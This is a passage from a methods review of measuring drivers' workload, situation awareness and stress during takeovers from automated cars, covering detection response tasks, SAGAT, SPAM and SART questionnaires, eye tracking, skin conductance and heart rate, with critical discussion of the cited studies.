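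They also warned that, for cultural reasons, people in some countries may find it harder to admit that a task was a struggle. They therefore suggested combining ratings with measures of performance and, if possible, body signals. They did not expect these measures to correlate, since one would be enough if they always did.

Matthews, De Winter and Hancock suggest treating workload ratings as people's perceptions of themselves, which are only loosely related to how the brain handles the task. On this view, a low rating is good evidence that drivers found a takeover easy, but much weaker evidence that they could have coped with a motorcycle appearing in the next lane.

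There is also no score above which workload is too high. Hart thought in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a limit that would hold across tasks. Such a limit is hard to set because average ratings for ordinary manual driving ranged from 23% to 66% of the scale in the studies that Stapel and colleagues reviewed. De Waard and Lewis-Evans conclude that ratings alone can only be used to compare conditions that the same people have experienced. A team can use the index to show that its new warning sound is less demanding than the old one, but not that the new sound's workload is low enough.

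### Added tasks and the detection response task

An added task measures spare capacity, which is the driver's capability minus the demand of the main task. The best-known version is the detection response task, standardized as ISO 17488. The driver presses a button whenever a signal appears, and the researchers record the response time and the share of signals missed. Stapel and colleagues used a one-second tone that came every 3 to 5 seconds and strapped the button to the driver's right index finger. They told drivers to press it as soon as they heard the tone but to keep their attention on the road.

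The signal should use a sense that the main task leaves free. A tone or vibration hardly interferes with watching the road, so a slow response suggests that the driver was mentally busy rather than looking elsewhere. In a Level 3 car, the choice of signal depends on the non-driving task. For example, a vibration is better if a film's soundtrack might drown out a tone.

This method suits the automated phase because the person is not steering, so the task cannot disturb the driving, and there is time to collect enough responses. Stapel and colleagues presented 72 tones in five minutes. A team could use the task to find out whether writing an email occupies people more than watching a film before the takeover request. However, a signal every few seconds may keep people alert who would otherwise have become drowsy.

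The method works badly during the takeover. With a signal every 3 to 5 seconds, a 7-second time budget contains only one to three signals, too few for a stable average from one driver. The driver also needs both hands and may ignore the button, so a missed signal could mean either that the driver was overloaded or that they chose to focus on driving.

In a study on real roads, Stapel and colleagues found that drivers responded to tones more slowly during lane changes, by 240 milliseconds if they had experience of automation and 261 milliseconds if they didn't. Experienced drivers missed 12% of the tones and the others missed 19%. The delay was about as large as that from a memory task in which people recall the previous item in a series. Talking also slowed responses by 240 milliseconds, so conversation with a passenger could be mistaken for a lane change in the data unless someone codes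 the video.

A reasonable compromise is to stop the signals at the takeover request and restart them once the car is stable in its lane. This leaves the takeover undisturbed and still lets researchers measure how long the driver's spare capacity takes to recover. To check whether the task changes the driver's state in the automated phase, they can ask for a spoken workload rating just before and just after a block of signals, as Stapel and colleagues did.

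### When drivers feel relieved but respond more slowly

Stapel and colleagues used the detection response task alongside the Raw TLX in an experiment on Dutch motorways. Sixteen people drove a Tesla Model S, both manually and with its automation, on a busy ring road around Amsterdam and on a quiet, straight motorway. Half were Tesla owners who already knew the automation, and half had never used driving automation. The automation was Level 2, so drivers had to watch the road throughout.

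Both the ratings and the detection response task showed higher workload in busier traffic. Tesla owners rated their workload lower with the automation on than when driving manually, and newcomers reported little difference. But drivers did worse on the detection response task with the automation on, particularly in busy traffic. Stapel and colleagues concluded that drivers underestimate how demanding it is to monitor a car attentively.

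The measures may also have captured different things. Automation removes steering and pedal work, and drivers may reasonably report that as relief even if watching the system takes more attention. The measures also covered different periods, since drivers filled in the index after each ten-minute condition, while the tones ran only in the second half.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Missing data limited the analysis of the tones to 14 of the 16 drivers. An earlier account of the experiment, *Driver behavior and workload in an on-road automated vehicle*, put the demand of monitoring at about the level of manual driving, while the 2019 article put it higher. Both report that the automation did not reduce the demand on attention, regardless of how the Tesla owners felt. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) still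 describes the research on automation and workload as mixed.

The result does not apply directly to Level 3, where people may stop monitoring. It is still a reason not to rely on ratings to decide whether drivers have spare capacity. A driver who has got used to the automation may honestly report an easy drive and still respond slowly.

### Steering variability

Researchers can also estimate workload from steering, which requires no questionnaire or extra task. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the steering wheel angle, or how far the wheel typically strays from its average position. The idea is that a busy driver neglects small, regular corrections and then has to make larger ones.

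In a takeover, the evasive manoeuvre itself moves the wheel, which can hide the effect of workload on steering. Suppose a driver brakes without leaving the lane and makes steering corrections with a standard deviation of 1 degree over a ten-second recording. If high workload doubles this to 2 degrees, the difference is easy to see. But if the driver changes lanes, turning the wheel smoothly 10 degrees one way and 10 degrees the other over three of the ten seconds, that movement alone produces a standard deviation of about 3.9 degrees. With the corrections added, the total is 4.0 degrees at low workload and 4.4 at high workload.

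In this example (the angles are invented), doubling the corrections raises the measure by only 9%, but changing lanes instead of braking quadruples it. A team comparing two warning sounds this way might learn only that one led more people to change lanes.

Comparing only drivers who made the same manoeuvre only partly solves the problem, because drivers choose the manoeuvre themselves and workload may influence that choice. It is better to start measuring once the car has settled in its lane and compare the result with the same driver's ordinary manual driving on a similar road. Another option is steering entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the wheel's next position from its previous ones. Liang and colleagues mention it as a possible part of a combined score. A smooth lane change is fairly predictable, so it should distort this measure less than abrupt corrections do.

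Even after the manoeuvre, unsteady steering can have causes other than workload. In an experiment reported by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, people who had been watching a video or reading news took over as quickly as people without a task but controlled the car's position in the lane less well. They may have been mentally busy, or just had their eyes off the road for longer.

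Steady steering is equally hard to interpret. Stapel and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that mental load interferes only with tasks people have not yet learned to do automatically. Experienced drivers keep their lane largely by habit, so they could steer steadily while thinking hard about the traffic.

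## Measuring situation awareness with questions and gaze

A driver can steer smoothly around the broken-down van and rate the takeover as easy without noticing the lorry catching up in the next lane. To find out whether the driver noticed it, researchers can ask questions or record where the driver looked. Most of their methods build on the work of the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided situation awareness into three levels: perception (level 1), understanding (level 2) and anticipation (level 3).

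### Three ways of asking

Endsley also devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions about the traffic. If the freeze comes three seconds after the takeover request, the questions might be:

- **Level 1:** "Which lanes had other vehicles in them?"
- **Level 2:** "Was the lorry behind you going faster than you, slower, or at the same speed?"
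- **Level 3:** "Would the gap on your left still have been free three seconds later?"

The simulator stores the position and speed of every vehicle, so the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends questions that are clear, concern only what the person needs to know and leave no doubt about which answer is correct. "How dangerous was the lorry?" would not meet the last requirement.

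The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues used with air traffic controllers in 1998, asks questions while the simulation keeps running. In a driving study, a voice might ask "Is the lane on your left free?", and the researchers record the answer and how long it takes. The driver can still see the road and may put off the question until there is time for it. A driver who knows the situation should answer at once, or at least know which mirror to check.

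In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which Taylor developed for aircrew, people rate themselves afterwards. A short version has three ratings, for example from 1 to 7. They cover how much attention the situation demanded, how much the person could supply, and how well they understood what was going on. An item for a takeover could be "How well did you understand what the traffic around you was doing when you took over?" The score is:

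situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

A driver who takes over in dense traffic and rates understanding at 6, demand at 6 and supply at 5 has a SART score of 6 − (6 − 5) = 5. Another who takes over on an empty road and gives ratings of 3, 2 and 5 scores 3 − (2 − 5) = 6. The second driver rated understanding half as high but has the higher score because the situation was easy. A new warning sound that made takeovers less demanding could therefore raise the SART score even if drivers knew no more about the traffic.

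### Fitting the questions into a takeover

Freezing the simulation three seconds after the takeover request interrupts the average driver just as they are starting to steer or brake. If the simulation ends there, that takeover provides no data on lane keeping or time to collision. If it resumes, the driver has had a pause and has learned from the question about the lorry that there is one. Köhn and colleagues considered SAGAT for a takeover study but decided against it. According to *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021), they were concerned that the interruptions could draw drivers back into the driving task, which is what a takeover study needs to observe.

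One way around this is to freeze only some takeovers. Each driver might go through eight, of which three stop for good after two, four or six seconds, in an order the driver cannot predict. The team would use the frozen takeovers to measure how knowledge of the traffic builds up, and the other five to measure how people drive. However, the answers and the driving would come from different takeovers, so the team could not check directly whether drivers who knew about the lorry handled that takeover better. Drivers may also start checking their mirrors because they expect questions, so it makes sense to leave the first takeover uninterrupted.

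SPAM leaves even less time for questions. A spoken question takes about two seconds. If it starts one second after the request and the driver answers one second after it ends, four of the seven seconds have gone, and the car has covered 133 of the 233 metres to the van. There is time for one question at most. It adds to the driver's workload when they are already busy, and a question about the left lane also prompts them to look there. Drivers who delay their answer until after the lane change are less busy and better informed by then, so the answer no longer describes what they knew when they acted.

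SART does not interrupt the driver, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, people cannot report what they missed. A driver who never saw a lorry has no reason to give a low rating. The outcome can also influence the rating. A driver who changed lanes without looking and happened to find the lane empty may remember the takeover as well controlled. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* used SART to avoid disturbing drivers, but acknowledges that the ratings covered the whole takeover and not just the interval between the two warnings, which was the focus of the experiment.

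*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, found that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM reported no significant correlation. Endsley argues that this is because self-ratings reflect workload and people's confidence in their awareness. If so, SART is a poor substitute for SAGAT, but confidence is still worth measuring, because drivers who rate their understanding highly and then get the SAGAT questions wrong are probably the most likely to pull out in front of a lorry.

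### Endsley's comparison of SAGAT and SPAM

The main evidence for choosing between the two is Endsley's meta-analysis, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021. Endsley calculated sensitivity as the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, for example between two display designs.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% (152 studies) | 64% |
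| Studies in which the questions harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with task performance | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Endsley found that SAGAT was even more sensitive when researchers used it as intended, with freezes during the task, enough participants and separate analysis of each question or level. Sensitivity was 94% in the 64 studies that met these conditions. It was lower when researchers asked the questions only at the end or combined all the answers into one score. A takeover study should therefore report the three levels separately, since drivers may well know that a lorry is there but not that it is catching up with them.

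The correlations with performance have drawn the most criticism. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. They re-examined 38 of the papers and found 241 correlations, 124 of which this filter had removed. With the filter, the average correlation was 0.46, which would mean that awareness accounts for about 21% of the variance in performance. Without it, the average was 0.29, or about 8% of the variance.

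Filtering by significance inflates the average because small studies can only reach significance with large correlations. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to be at least about 0.34 to pass a one-sided test. Endsley also scored each paper on how well awareness predicted performance, and a single significant result was enough for full marks. If the true correlation is 0.29, a paper with 24 participants and three tests of that correlation has about a 79% chance of full marks.

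Endsley used the filter because not every kind of awareness matters for every kind of performance. This is reasonable, since knowing about the lorry may not affect how hard a driver brakes. But Bakdash and colleagues object that Endsley decided what was relevant by looking at the results, so the analysis was very unlikely to contradict the theory. Their own 0.29 may also be slightly high, because they had to leave out results that papers described only as "not significant". A later meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 87 studies and also found a moderate link between awareness and performance.

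The sensitivity figures don't depend on the filtered correlations, but they have a similar weakness. Studies that find no difference are harder to publish, and published studies may have used better questions than the average team would write. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity came from reviews by its inventor, although the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

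How the freeze affects awareness itself is also unsettled. The questions may cue people to recall things they had hardly registered, or change what they think is important. People also have to answer from memory, so a driver who checks the mirror whenever necessary could score lower than one who memorises the scene. Endsley found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory, which weakens the concern about memory. Despite these concerns, *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the best current method. For takeovers, the case for SAGAT over SPAM is stronger than these averages suggest, because a takeover leaves so little time for talking.

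### What the questions should cover

In *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, Tan and Zhang (2025) reviewed 34 studies of takeovers and identified 23 factors that influence a driver's awareness. They sorted these factors into four groups: the task and the system, the situation, the individual and the non-driving task. A team comparing two warning sounds is changing one factor in the first group, so it has to keep the traffic, the drivers and the non-driving task, such as watching a film, comparable across both sounds.

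Tan and Zhang examine which components of awareness matter for particular takeover events. To change lanes around the van, a driver has to know how far away it is, whether the next lane is free and how fast the vehicles in that lane are approaching. When a car ahead brakes suddenly, the driver needs to know its distance and closing speed before checking the mirrors. Researchers therefore have to write SAGAT questions for each scenario, and scores from different scenarios are not directly comparable.

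Tan and Zhang consider self-ratings practical for automated-driving experiments but warn that the outcome can bias SART. They say SAGAT questions should be relevant, cover everything the driver needs to know and come at random times. Some researchers combine SAGAT with self-ratings. *Understanding drivers’ situation awareness in highly automated driving* used SAGAT, SART and eye tracking with 39 people, who experienced takeover requests with different traffic densities, road types and time budgets.

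*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* criticizes earlier attempts to measure awareness in driving because whoever writes the questions decides in advance what awareness consists of. Some drivers may handle the van well by staying in their lane and braking, without needing to know about the lorry, but they would fail two of the three sample questions. One remedy is to watch experienced drivers deal with the scenario first, ask them what they were paying attention to, and write the questions from their answers.

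### Recording where drivers look

Eye tracking doesn't require the driver to stop or answer anything. The tracker records fixations, in which the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Researchers divide the driver's view into areas, such as the road ahead, each mirror and the screen with the film, and measure how often and how long the driver looks at each. *PADA-AD Test*, a standardised simulator test of takeovers, calls for recording how soon after the takeover request drivers look at certain areas and how their glances are distributed.

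| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first glance at the road | Time from the takeover request to the first fixation on the road | Drivers look up quickly whether or not they take anything in |
| Share of time on the road | Time spent looking at the road, divided by the length of the recording | Staring at the van counts as much as scanning the traffic |
| Glances at mirrors | Number of fixations on each mirror before the first deliberate input | A driver who only brakes may not need the side mirrors |
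| Spread of gaze | Standard deviation of the horizontal direction of gaze | The same spread can come from checking mirrors or from looking at a phone |

The share of time spent looking at the road can rank drivers in the wrong order. Suppose two drivers both look up from the film 0.8 seconds after the request. In the rest of the 7-second time budget, one looks at the road for 5 seconds and the mirrors for 1.2 seconds, while the other looks only at the road, for 6.2 seconds. Their shares are 71% and 89%, so the driver who never checked for the lorry gets the better result. Counting the mirrors as part of the road would correct the order but give both drivers 89%, so it is more informative to report the road and the mirrors separately.

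### Looking is not understanding

Eye tracking records only where the eyes point, so at best it covers level 1. A driver can look straight at the lorry while thinking about something else, or notice it from the corner of an eye without fixating on it. Braunagel and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, predicted drivers' readiness to take over with only about 60% accuracy when they used glances at the road alone.

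Gaze may be a better measure than questions for some purposes. In a 2019 experiment, de Winter and colleagues had people watch six dials with moving pointers and recorded whether they looked at a dial within half a second of its pointer crossing a threshold. This gaze score correlated more strongly with how well people did the task than their answers to SAGAT-style questions did. However, a lane change requires more judgement than watching dials, which consists mostly of looking at the right place at the right time.

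Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, compared gaze with direct measures of awareness across many kinds of work. Awareness scores correlated significantly with at least one gaze measure in four of the ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant, and in three of the five that used SART. As in Endsley's analysis, this is a low bar, because a study that tests five independent gaze measures has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant correlation when no relation exists. Measures that people control, such as how often and how long they look at something, correlated with awareness, but blinks and pupil size, which people do not control, did not.

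Spread of gaze is the hardest of the four measures to interpret because its meaning changes during the takeover. *Situational Awareness Assessment of Drivers Boosted by Eye-Tracking Metrics*, a literature review, associates more widely spread attention with greater awareness. This makes sense while the car is driving itself, when a driver who occasionally looks up from a film has a wider gaze than one who is absorbed in it. Du and colleagues found in 2020 that drivers' gaze narrowed in this phase when their non-driving task was mentally harder.

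In the first two or three seconds after the request, a wide gaze is still a good sign, since the driver has to find the van, the lane markings and the traffic behind. But a driver whose eyes are still jumping from mirror to mirror after five seconds may not have found what they need. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work linking very high numbers of fixations to difficulty in gathering information when a scene is complex. A single average over the whole takeover would mix the useful search with the confusion. Researchers can instead calculate the spread of gaze separately before the request, between the request and the first deliberate input, and after that input, and check which areas the driver looked at.

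### Predicting awareness from gaze

If a car could estimate a driver's situation awareness from gaze, it could do so continuously and without asking questions. Zhou and colleagues tried this with an existing dataset in which 32 people each watched 33 motorway videos from the driver's seat (the article's abstract swaps the two numbers). After each video, which lasted between 1 and 20 seconds, people rebuilt the scene by placing the other cars on a screen and indicating whether each was faster or slower than their own. The researchers scored each reconstruction on the number, positions and speeds of the cars, and combined the results into an awareness score from 0 to 1.

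They then trained LightGBM, a machine-learning model that adds up the results of many small decision trees, to predict this score from gaze. Its typical error was 0.121 on the 0-to-1 scale, slightly lower than the 0.126 of ordinary linear regression. The errors are a safer comparison than the correlations between predicted and actual scores, which were 0.719 for LightGBM and 0.361 for linear regression. Another tree-based model reached a correlation of 0.691 even though its error was slightly larger than that of linear regression. The researchers also ran the tree models and the regression in different software, which may have calculated the correlation differently.

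Predicted awareness was higher with more fixations on the rear-view mirror and lower with more fixations on the road. For one person who had watched a 20-second video, the model started from an average of 0.711. Seven fixations on the mirror raised the prediction by about 0.04, and 26 on the road lowered it by about 0.02. The other gaze measures brought the final prediction to 0.727, close to the actual score of 0.747.

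People who watch for longer have time for more fixations, so the model may have partly estimated viewing time. When Zhou and colleagues gave a second model every variable, the length of the video was the most important one. They also seem to have tested the model on new videos but with participants who were already in the training data, which is easier than predicting a new driver's awareness. The participants sat in front of a monitor and did not drive, which the researchers name as a limitation.

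Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*. The car drove at 100 km/h and issued a takeover request 5 seconds before either a motorway exit or a point where nothing happened. Until then, participants watched videos and answered questions about them, or read news and sent messages. The researchers recruited 42 people and, after discarding incomplete recordings and other invalid trials, kept 108 takeovers from 27 of them.

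Wan and colleagues combined pupil size, saccade duration and fixation duration from the 5 seconds before the takeover request into one score. They set the weights with a formula based on how much each measure varies and how little it overlaps with the others, and all three weights came out close to a third. A LightGBM model then used the score, along with the driver's age, gender and experience, the non-driving task and the takeover scenario, to predict how quickly people pressed a "takeover" button. It was right 81.8% of the time, and the gaze score contributed the most, at 29.4%.

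The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 22 takeovers, so 81.8% means 18 correct predictions, compared with 16 for the next best model. With so few cases, the best model's true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 60% and 93%. Pressing a button is also an earlier and simpler act than the first deliberate steering or braking, which usually marks the end of the takeover time.

It is also doubtful that the score measures awareness. Nobody asked the drivers what they knew about the road, and Wan and colleagues state that the score is only an indirect estimate. They treated long fixations as a sign of low awareness, but in Zhou and colleagues' data longer fixations went with higher awareness. Both could be right, because a long look may help a driver remember the traffic only if it is directed at the traffic rather than at a news article. In the 5 seconds before the request, however,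 the drivers were probably looking at the article, so their eye movements would mainly show how they read or watched. That may help to predict a slow reaction without showing what they knew about the road.

*Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* (Araluce, Bergasa and colleagues, 2022) measured situation awareness by what the driver was looking at. Twenty people in a simulator approached a slower vehicle, in some runs with another car passing on the left. They got control 4.5 seconds after the takeover request. An ordinary camera tracked their gaze, and the simulator identified the object at each point on the screen. The researchers compared the objects each driver looked at with those a supervisor thought the driver should have looked at.

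This method comes closer to the SAGAT questions than the other two approaches because it distinguishes a glance at the passing car from a glance at the sky. Like the questions, it has the weakness that the result depends on the supervisor's list. A team could test the method by freezing some of the takeovers and asking about the same objects. If drivers who had looked at the passing car were often unable to say whether it was faster than their own, the team would need a second measure for level 2 situation awareness.

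## Measuring stress with ratings, skin conductance and heart rate

Researchers can measure how stressful a takeover was by asking the driver to rate it or by recording the driver's skin conductance and heart rate. An eye tracker can show that the driver looked at a lorry in the mirror, but not whether the lorry frightened them.

### Asking about stress

The shortest method is a single question. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (el Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator experiment in which 45 people, divided into three groups, each had four takeovers. Right after each takeover request (TOR), they were asked "How stressful was this TOR on a scale from 1 to 5?" One group heard only a warning sound. The other two also had red or blue lighting in the cabin and a display telling them to brake.

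The average stress rating was 2.15 with the sound alone, 2.64 with red light and 2.70 with blue. The groups with lights reacted faster, after 2.81 and 3.08 seconds, compared with 3.23 seconds for the sound alone. A warning can therefore be more stressful and still get people to act sooner.

Each answer on this scale can only move by a whole point. The half-point gap between the groups would result if half the people in one group had answered one point higher. Averaging reveals such a gap between groups, but we can learn little from a single driver's move from 2 to 3. The groups also consisted of different people, who may have used the scale differently.

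Another reason for caution is that some of the low stress ratings may have come from drivers who did not know how late they were. The simulated car braked by itself whenever the time to collision fell below 2 seconds, which happened in most takeovers. With the sound alone, only 7.5% of takeovers succeeded without this help, yet most participants thought they had handled the situation themselves.

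Ratings of how positive and how aroused a driver feels can separate stress from excitement. *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) had participants rate the emotions that film clips had caused, using the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of drawn figures with one scale from negative to positive and another for arousal, each from 1 to 9. A stressed driver should score high on arousal and low on the negative-to-positive scale, as would an angry driver, while an excited driver should score high on both.

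Longer questionnaires, such as the Driver Stress Inventory, cover several aspects of how people usually react to driving, but they don't measure stress during a particular takeover. A team could use one before a study to check that two groups are equally prone to stress. Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2021) warn in *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress* that people report their own stress inaccurately, partly because their answers depend on neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions.

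### What the sensors pick up

Skin conductance depends on sweat glands, which the sympathetic nerves control as they prepare the body for action. Two electrodes pass a tiny current through the skin and measure how easily it flows, in microsiemens. *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation* describes electrodes on two fingers of the right hand, which a driver needs for steering. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, put them on the left foot.

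Researchers measure heart rate with either electrodes that detect the electrical signal of each beat (an electrocardiogram) or a light sensor on the ear lobe or wrist that detects the pulse. Sympathetic nerves speed the heart up and parasympathetic nerves slow it down, so their effects can partly cancel out.

Skin conductance and heart rate sometimes give different results. *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal* (Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2020) compared an automated vehicle's unexpected stop with an expected one. Skin conductance was higher at the unexpected stop. Heart rate was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

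### From raw signal to indicator

The skin conductance signal needs cleaning first, because a shifting electrode causes spikes and gaps. Software then splits the signal into a slow part, which is the background level, and a fast part, which contains the brief responses to particular events. For example, if a driver's skin conductance drifts from 5.0 to 5.3 microsiemens during a film and jumps to 5.9 a few seconds after the takeover request, the drift belongs to the slow part and the jump of 0.6 to the fast part.

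Separating the slow and fast parts of a skin conductance signal is harder when responses overlap. Programs such as Ledalab model each burst of nerve activity as producing a curve that rises quickly and falls slowly, then calculate which bursts would have produced the recorded signal. Researchers then summarise the fast part by its average, maximum, number of peaks or area under the curve.

For the heart, the software finds each beat and measures the intervals between beats. Suppose four successive intervals last 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds. They average 805 milliseconds, which is a heart rate of about 75 beats per minute. One common measure of heart rate variability, SDNN, is the standard deviation of the intervals, here about 13 milliseconds. Another, RMSSD, uses the differences between neighbouring intervals, here 20, −30 and 20:

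RMSSD = √((20² + 30² + 20²) / 3) ≈ 24 milliseconds

If the sensor misses one beat, the second and third intervals are recorded as one interval of 1,610 milliseconds, and RMSSD rises to 805 milliseconds. In a one-minute recording of similar beats, a single missed beat would still raise RMSSD from 24 to about 135 milliseconds.

Researchers therefore have to reject implausible intervals, and a lenient limit lets errors through. In a simulator experiment with 38 drivers, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026, *When Context Dominates*) discarded a recording if two neighbouring intervals differed by more than 2.5 seconds. At 75 beats per minute, a missed beat makes a difference of only about 0.8 seconds, so this limit would not catch it. The drivers' average RMSSD ranged from 169 to 233 milliseconds across the conditions, several times what healthy adults usually have at rest. Missed or false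 beats from the wrist sensor probably explain part of this difference.

The last step is to subtract each driver's baseline. If one driver's heart rate goes from 60 to 75 beats per minute and another's from 85 to 90, the second driver's is higher, but the first driver's has risen three times as much. *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023) contains signals from 346 people in six simulator experiments, with each indicator given both with and without this subtraction, so other researchers can check whether it helps.

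Studies record baselines in quite different ways:

- In *Classification of Drivers' Workload*, people watched the road for five minutes of automated driving, knowing that no takeover request could come.
- *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving* had 13 people drive for five minutes on a motorway with very little traffic.
- *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025) had people watch a ten-minute video of a car driving, with calm music.

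The automated drive is generally the best baseline for takeover studies because the driver's posture and surroundings stay the same, but the choice depends on the question. A team can use the last minute before the takeover request to measure the reaction to a warning sound, but it needs a period without the film to find out whether the film raised arousal.

In *Tracking Driving Stressors*, everyone drove freely first, then met the stressful events and then recovered. Because the order never changed, any slow drift over the session, from tiredness or warming skin, could look like an effect of stress.

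### Arousal without stress

Effort and excitement also raise arousal, so a driver's skin conductance may rise because a van was frightening or because a film was funny. Stress can even feel positive, a state Kerautret and colleagues call eustress.

A new warning sound might raise skin conductance more than the old one. If drivers also rate it as more stressful, the team has reason to redesign it. If they rate both sounds as equally stressful, the new one may only be more alerting, which could be its purpose.

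### An experiment with 102 drivers

The experiment by Du, Yang and Zhou shows what these signals can and cannot detect in a takeover. In a driving simulator, 102 university students with an average age of 22.9 each did eight takeovers, caused by events such as cyclists ahead, a construction zone or a sensor error on a bend. Sensor faults, simulator problems and motion sickness reduced the data from 816 takeovers to 683.

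Before each takeover request, the student did a memory task on a tablet for about 90 seconds. Two figures appeared in a grid of nine squares, and the student had to say whether their positions matched those shown one step earlier (easy) or two steps earlier (hard). A spoken "Takeover" alert then came 4 or 7 seconds before the car would reach the hazard. The oncoming lane held either no vehicles or 15 per kilometre. Du and colleagues varied the order of conditions across students.

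| Phase | Comparison | What changed | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory task | Hard task, compared with easy | Lower heart rate variability | 0.01 |
| Memory task | Hard task, compared with easy | Narrower horizontal spread of gaze | 0.16 |
| Memory task | Hard task, compared with easy | Less time looking at the road | 0.16 |
| Takeover | 4-second time budget, compared with 7 | Fewer blinks | 0.01 |
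| Takeover | 4-second time budget, compared with 7 | Higher average and maximum of fast skin conductance | 0.01 each |
| Takeover | Heavy oncoming traffic, compared with none | Heart rate rose more often | 0.11 (phi) |

The effect sizes in every row but the last are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation a condition accounts for after excluding the variation explained by other influences in the model. The harder memory task accounted for 16% of the variation in each gaze measure but only 1% in heart rate variability, and it did not significantly affect blinks. The takeover raised fast skin conductance compared with the memory task, with an effect size of 0.03.

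The heart rate result is weaker than it appears. Du and colleagues found that neither traffic, the time budget nor the memory task significantly affected the size of the heart rate change. They then sorted the takeovers by whether heart rate rose by at least 2 beats per minute, fell by at least 2, or did neither. It rose by at least 2 in 48% of takeovers with heavy traffic and 38% of those without. Phi, the measure of association for such counts, was 0.11, where 0 means no association.

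The average heart rates that Du and colleagues report for each group show why the two analyses differ. Heart rate rose more often in heavy traffic, but the rises were smaller, at 7.0 beats per minute compared with 9.9 without traffic. Across all takeovers, the average rise was nearly the same, at about 1.7 beats per minute in heavy traffic and 1.9 without traffic.

The baseline also seems to have affected the sorting. Heart rate during the memory task averaged 90 to 92 beats per minute in takeovers where it later fell, compared with about 81 where it later rose. Some of the falls may just have been a return to normal after an unusually high reading. The test also treated all 683 takeovers as independent, although each student contributed up to eight.

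Du and colleagues interpret the rises in heart rate as a sign that drivers were shutting out an overwhelming amount of traffic information. This follows an older theory that the heart speeds up when people shut out their surroundings and slows down when they take them in. Their interpretation is a guess, because nobody asked the students what they had noticed.

They also concluded that the 4-second budget caused more stress, not just more arousal, because fast skin conductance was higher when software judged the driver's facial expression to be more negative. The correlations were −0.158 for the maximum and −0.107 for the average, so expression accounted for at most 2.5% of the variation in skin conductance. A shorter budget may well be more stressful, but asking drivers how stressed they felt after each takeover would have given better evidence.

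After each takeover, the students rated their own performance from 0 to 100. These ratings hardly correlated with any of the signals:

| Signal after the request | Correlation with self-rated performance |
|---|---|
| Horizontal spread of gaze | −0.092 |
| Average of fast skin conductance | −0.055 |
| Change in heart rate | −0.051 |
| Maximum of fast skin conductance | −0.042 |
| Number of blinks | 0 |

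Only the correlation with gaze was statistically significant, and it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. Drivers may judge themselves inaccurately, which would make any real relation look weaker. Even so, the result does not support the idea that physically calm drivers consider their takeovers good.

### The body reacts after the driver has acted

Du and colleagues also compared the signals second by second. The students reacted after about 2.3 seconds on average, before the main changes in skin conductance and heart rate.

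| Time after the request | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.3 seconds | Average reaction |
| 2 to 4 seconds | Fewer blinks with the 4-second budget than with the 7-second one |
| 5 seconds | Fast skin conductance peaked |
| 5 to 9 seconds | Higher skin conductance with the 4-second budget |
| 12 to 27 seconds | More frequent rises in heart rate in heavy traffic |

Skin conductance peaked at second 5, so a car with a 4-second budget and unchanged speed would have reached the hazard before the peak. The car therefore cannot use the peak to decide whether the driver needs help with that takeover, but researchers can use it afterwards to compare how strongly two warnings aroused people. Sweat responses usually start one to three seconds after their cause, so this peak reflects the alert and the driver's first actions more than the end of the manoeuvre.

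Heart rate is harder to tie to one event. The heart can speed up within a second or two, so it had first responded before the effect of traffic became visible at second 12. Heart rate also reflects the alert and the steering, so over the following half minute it can indicate how arousing the whole episode was, but not which part caused the arousal.

Averaging over too long a period can hide a short response. The skin conductance difference lasted about 5 seconds, so a 30-second average would shrink it to about a sixth. It is better to choose the averaging window before looking at the data. For skin conductance, the window could be 5 to 10 seconds after the takeover request.

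Skin conductance and heart rate also take time to settle. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 simulator takeovers with a 5-second warning. Steering became steady about 8 seconds after the driver took over, and speed after 8 to 10 seconds. Skin conductance was still changing at 12 seconds, when their last measuring window began. They also cite earlier work in which the skin conductance response lasted about 20 seconds and the heart rate response almost 60.

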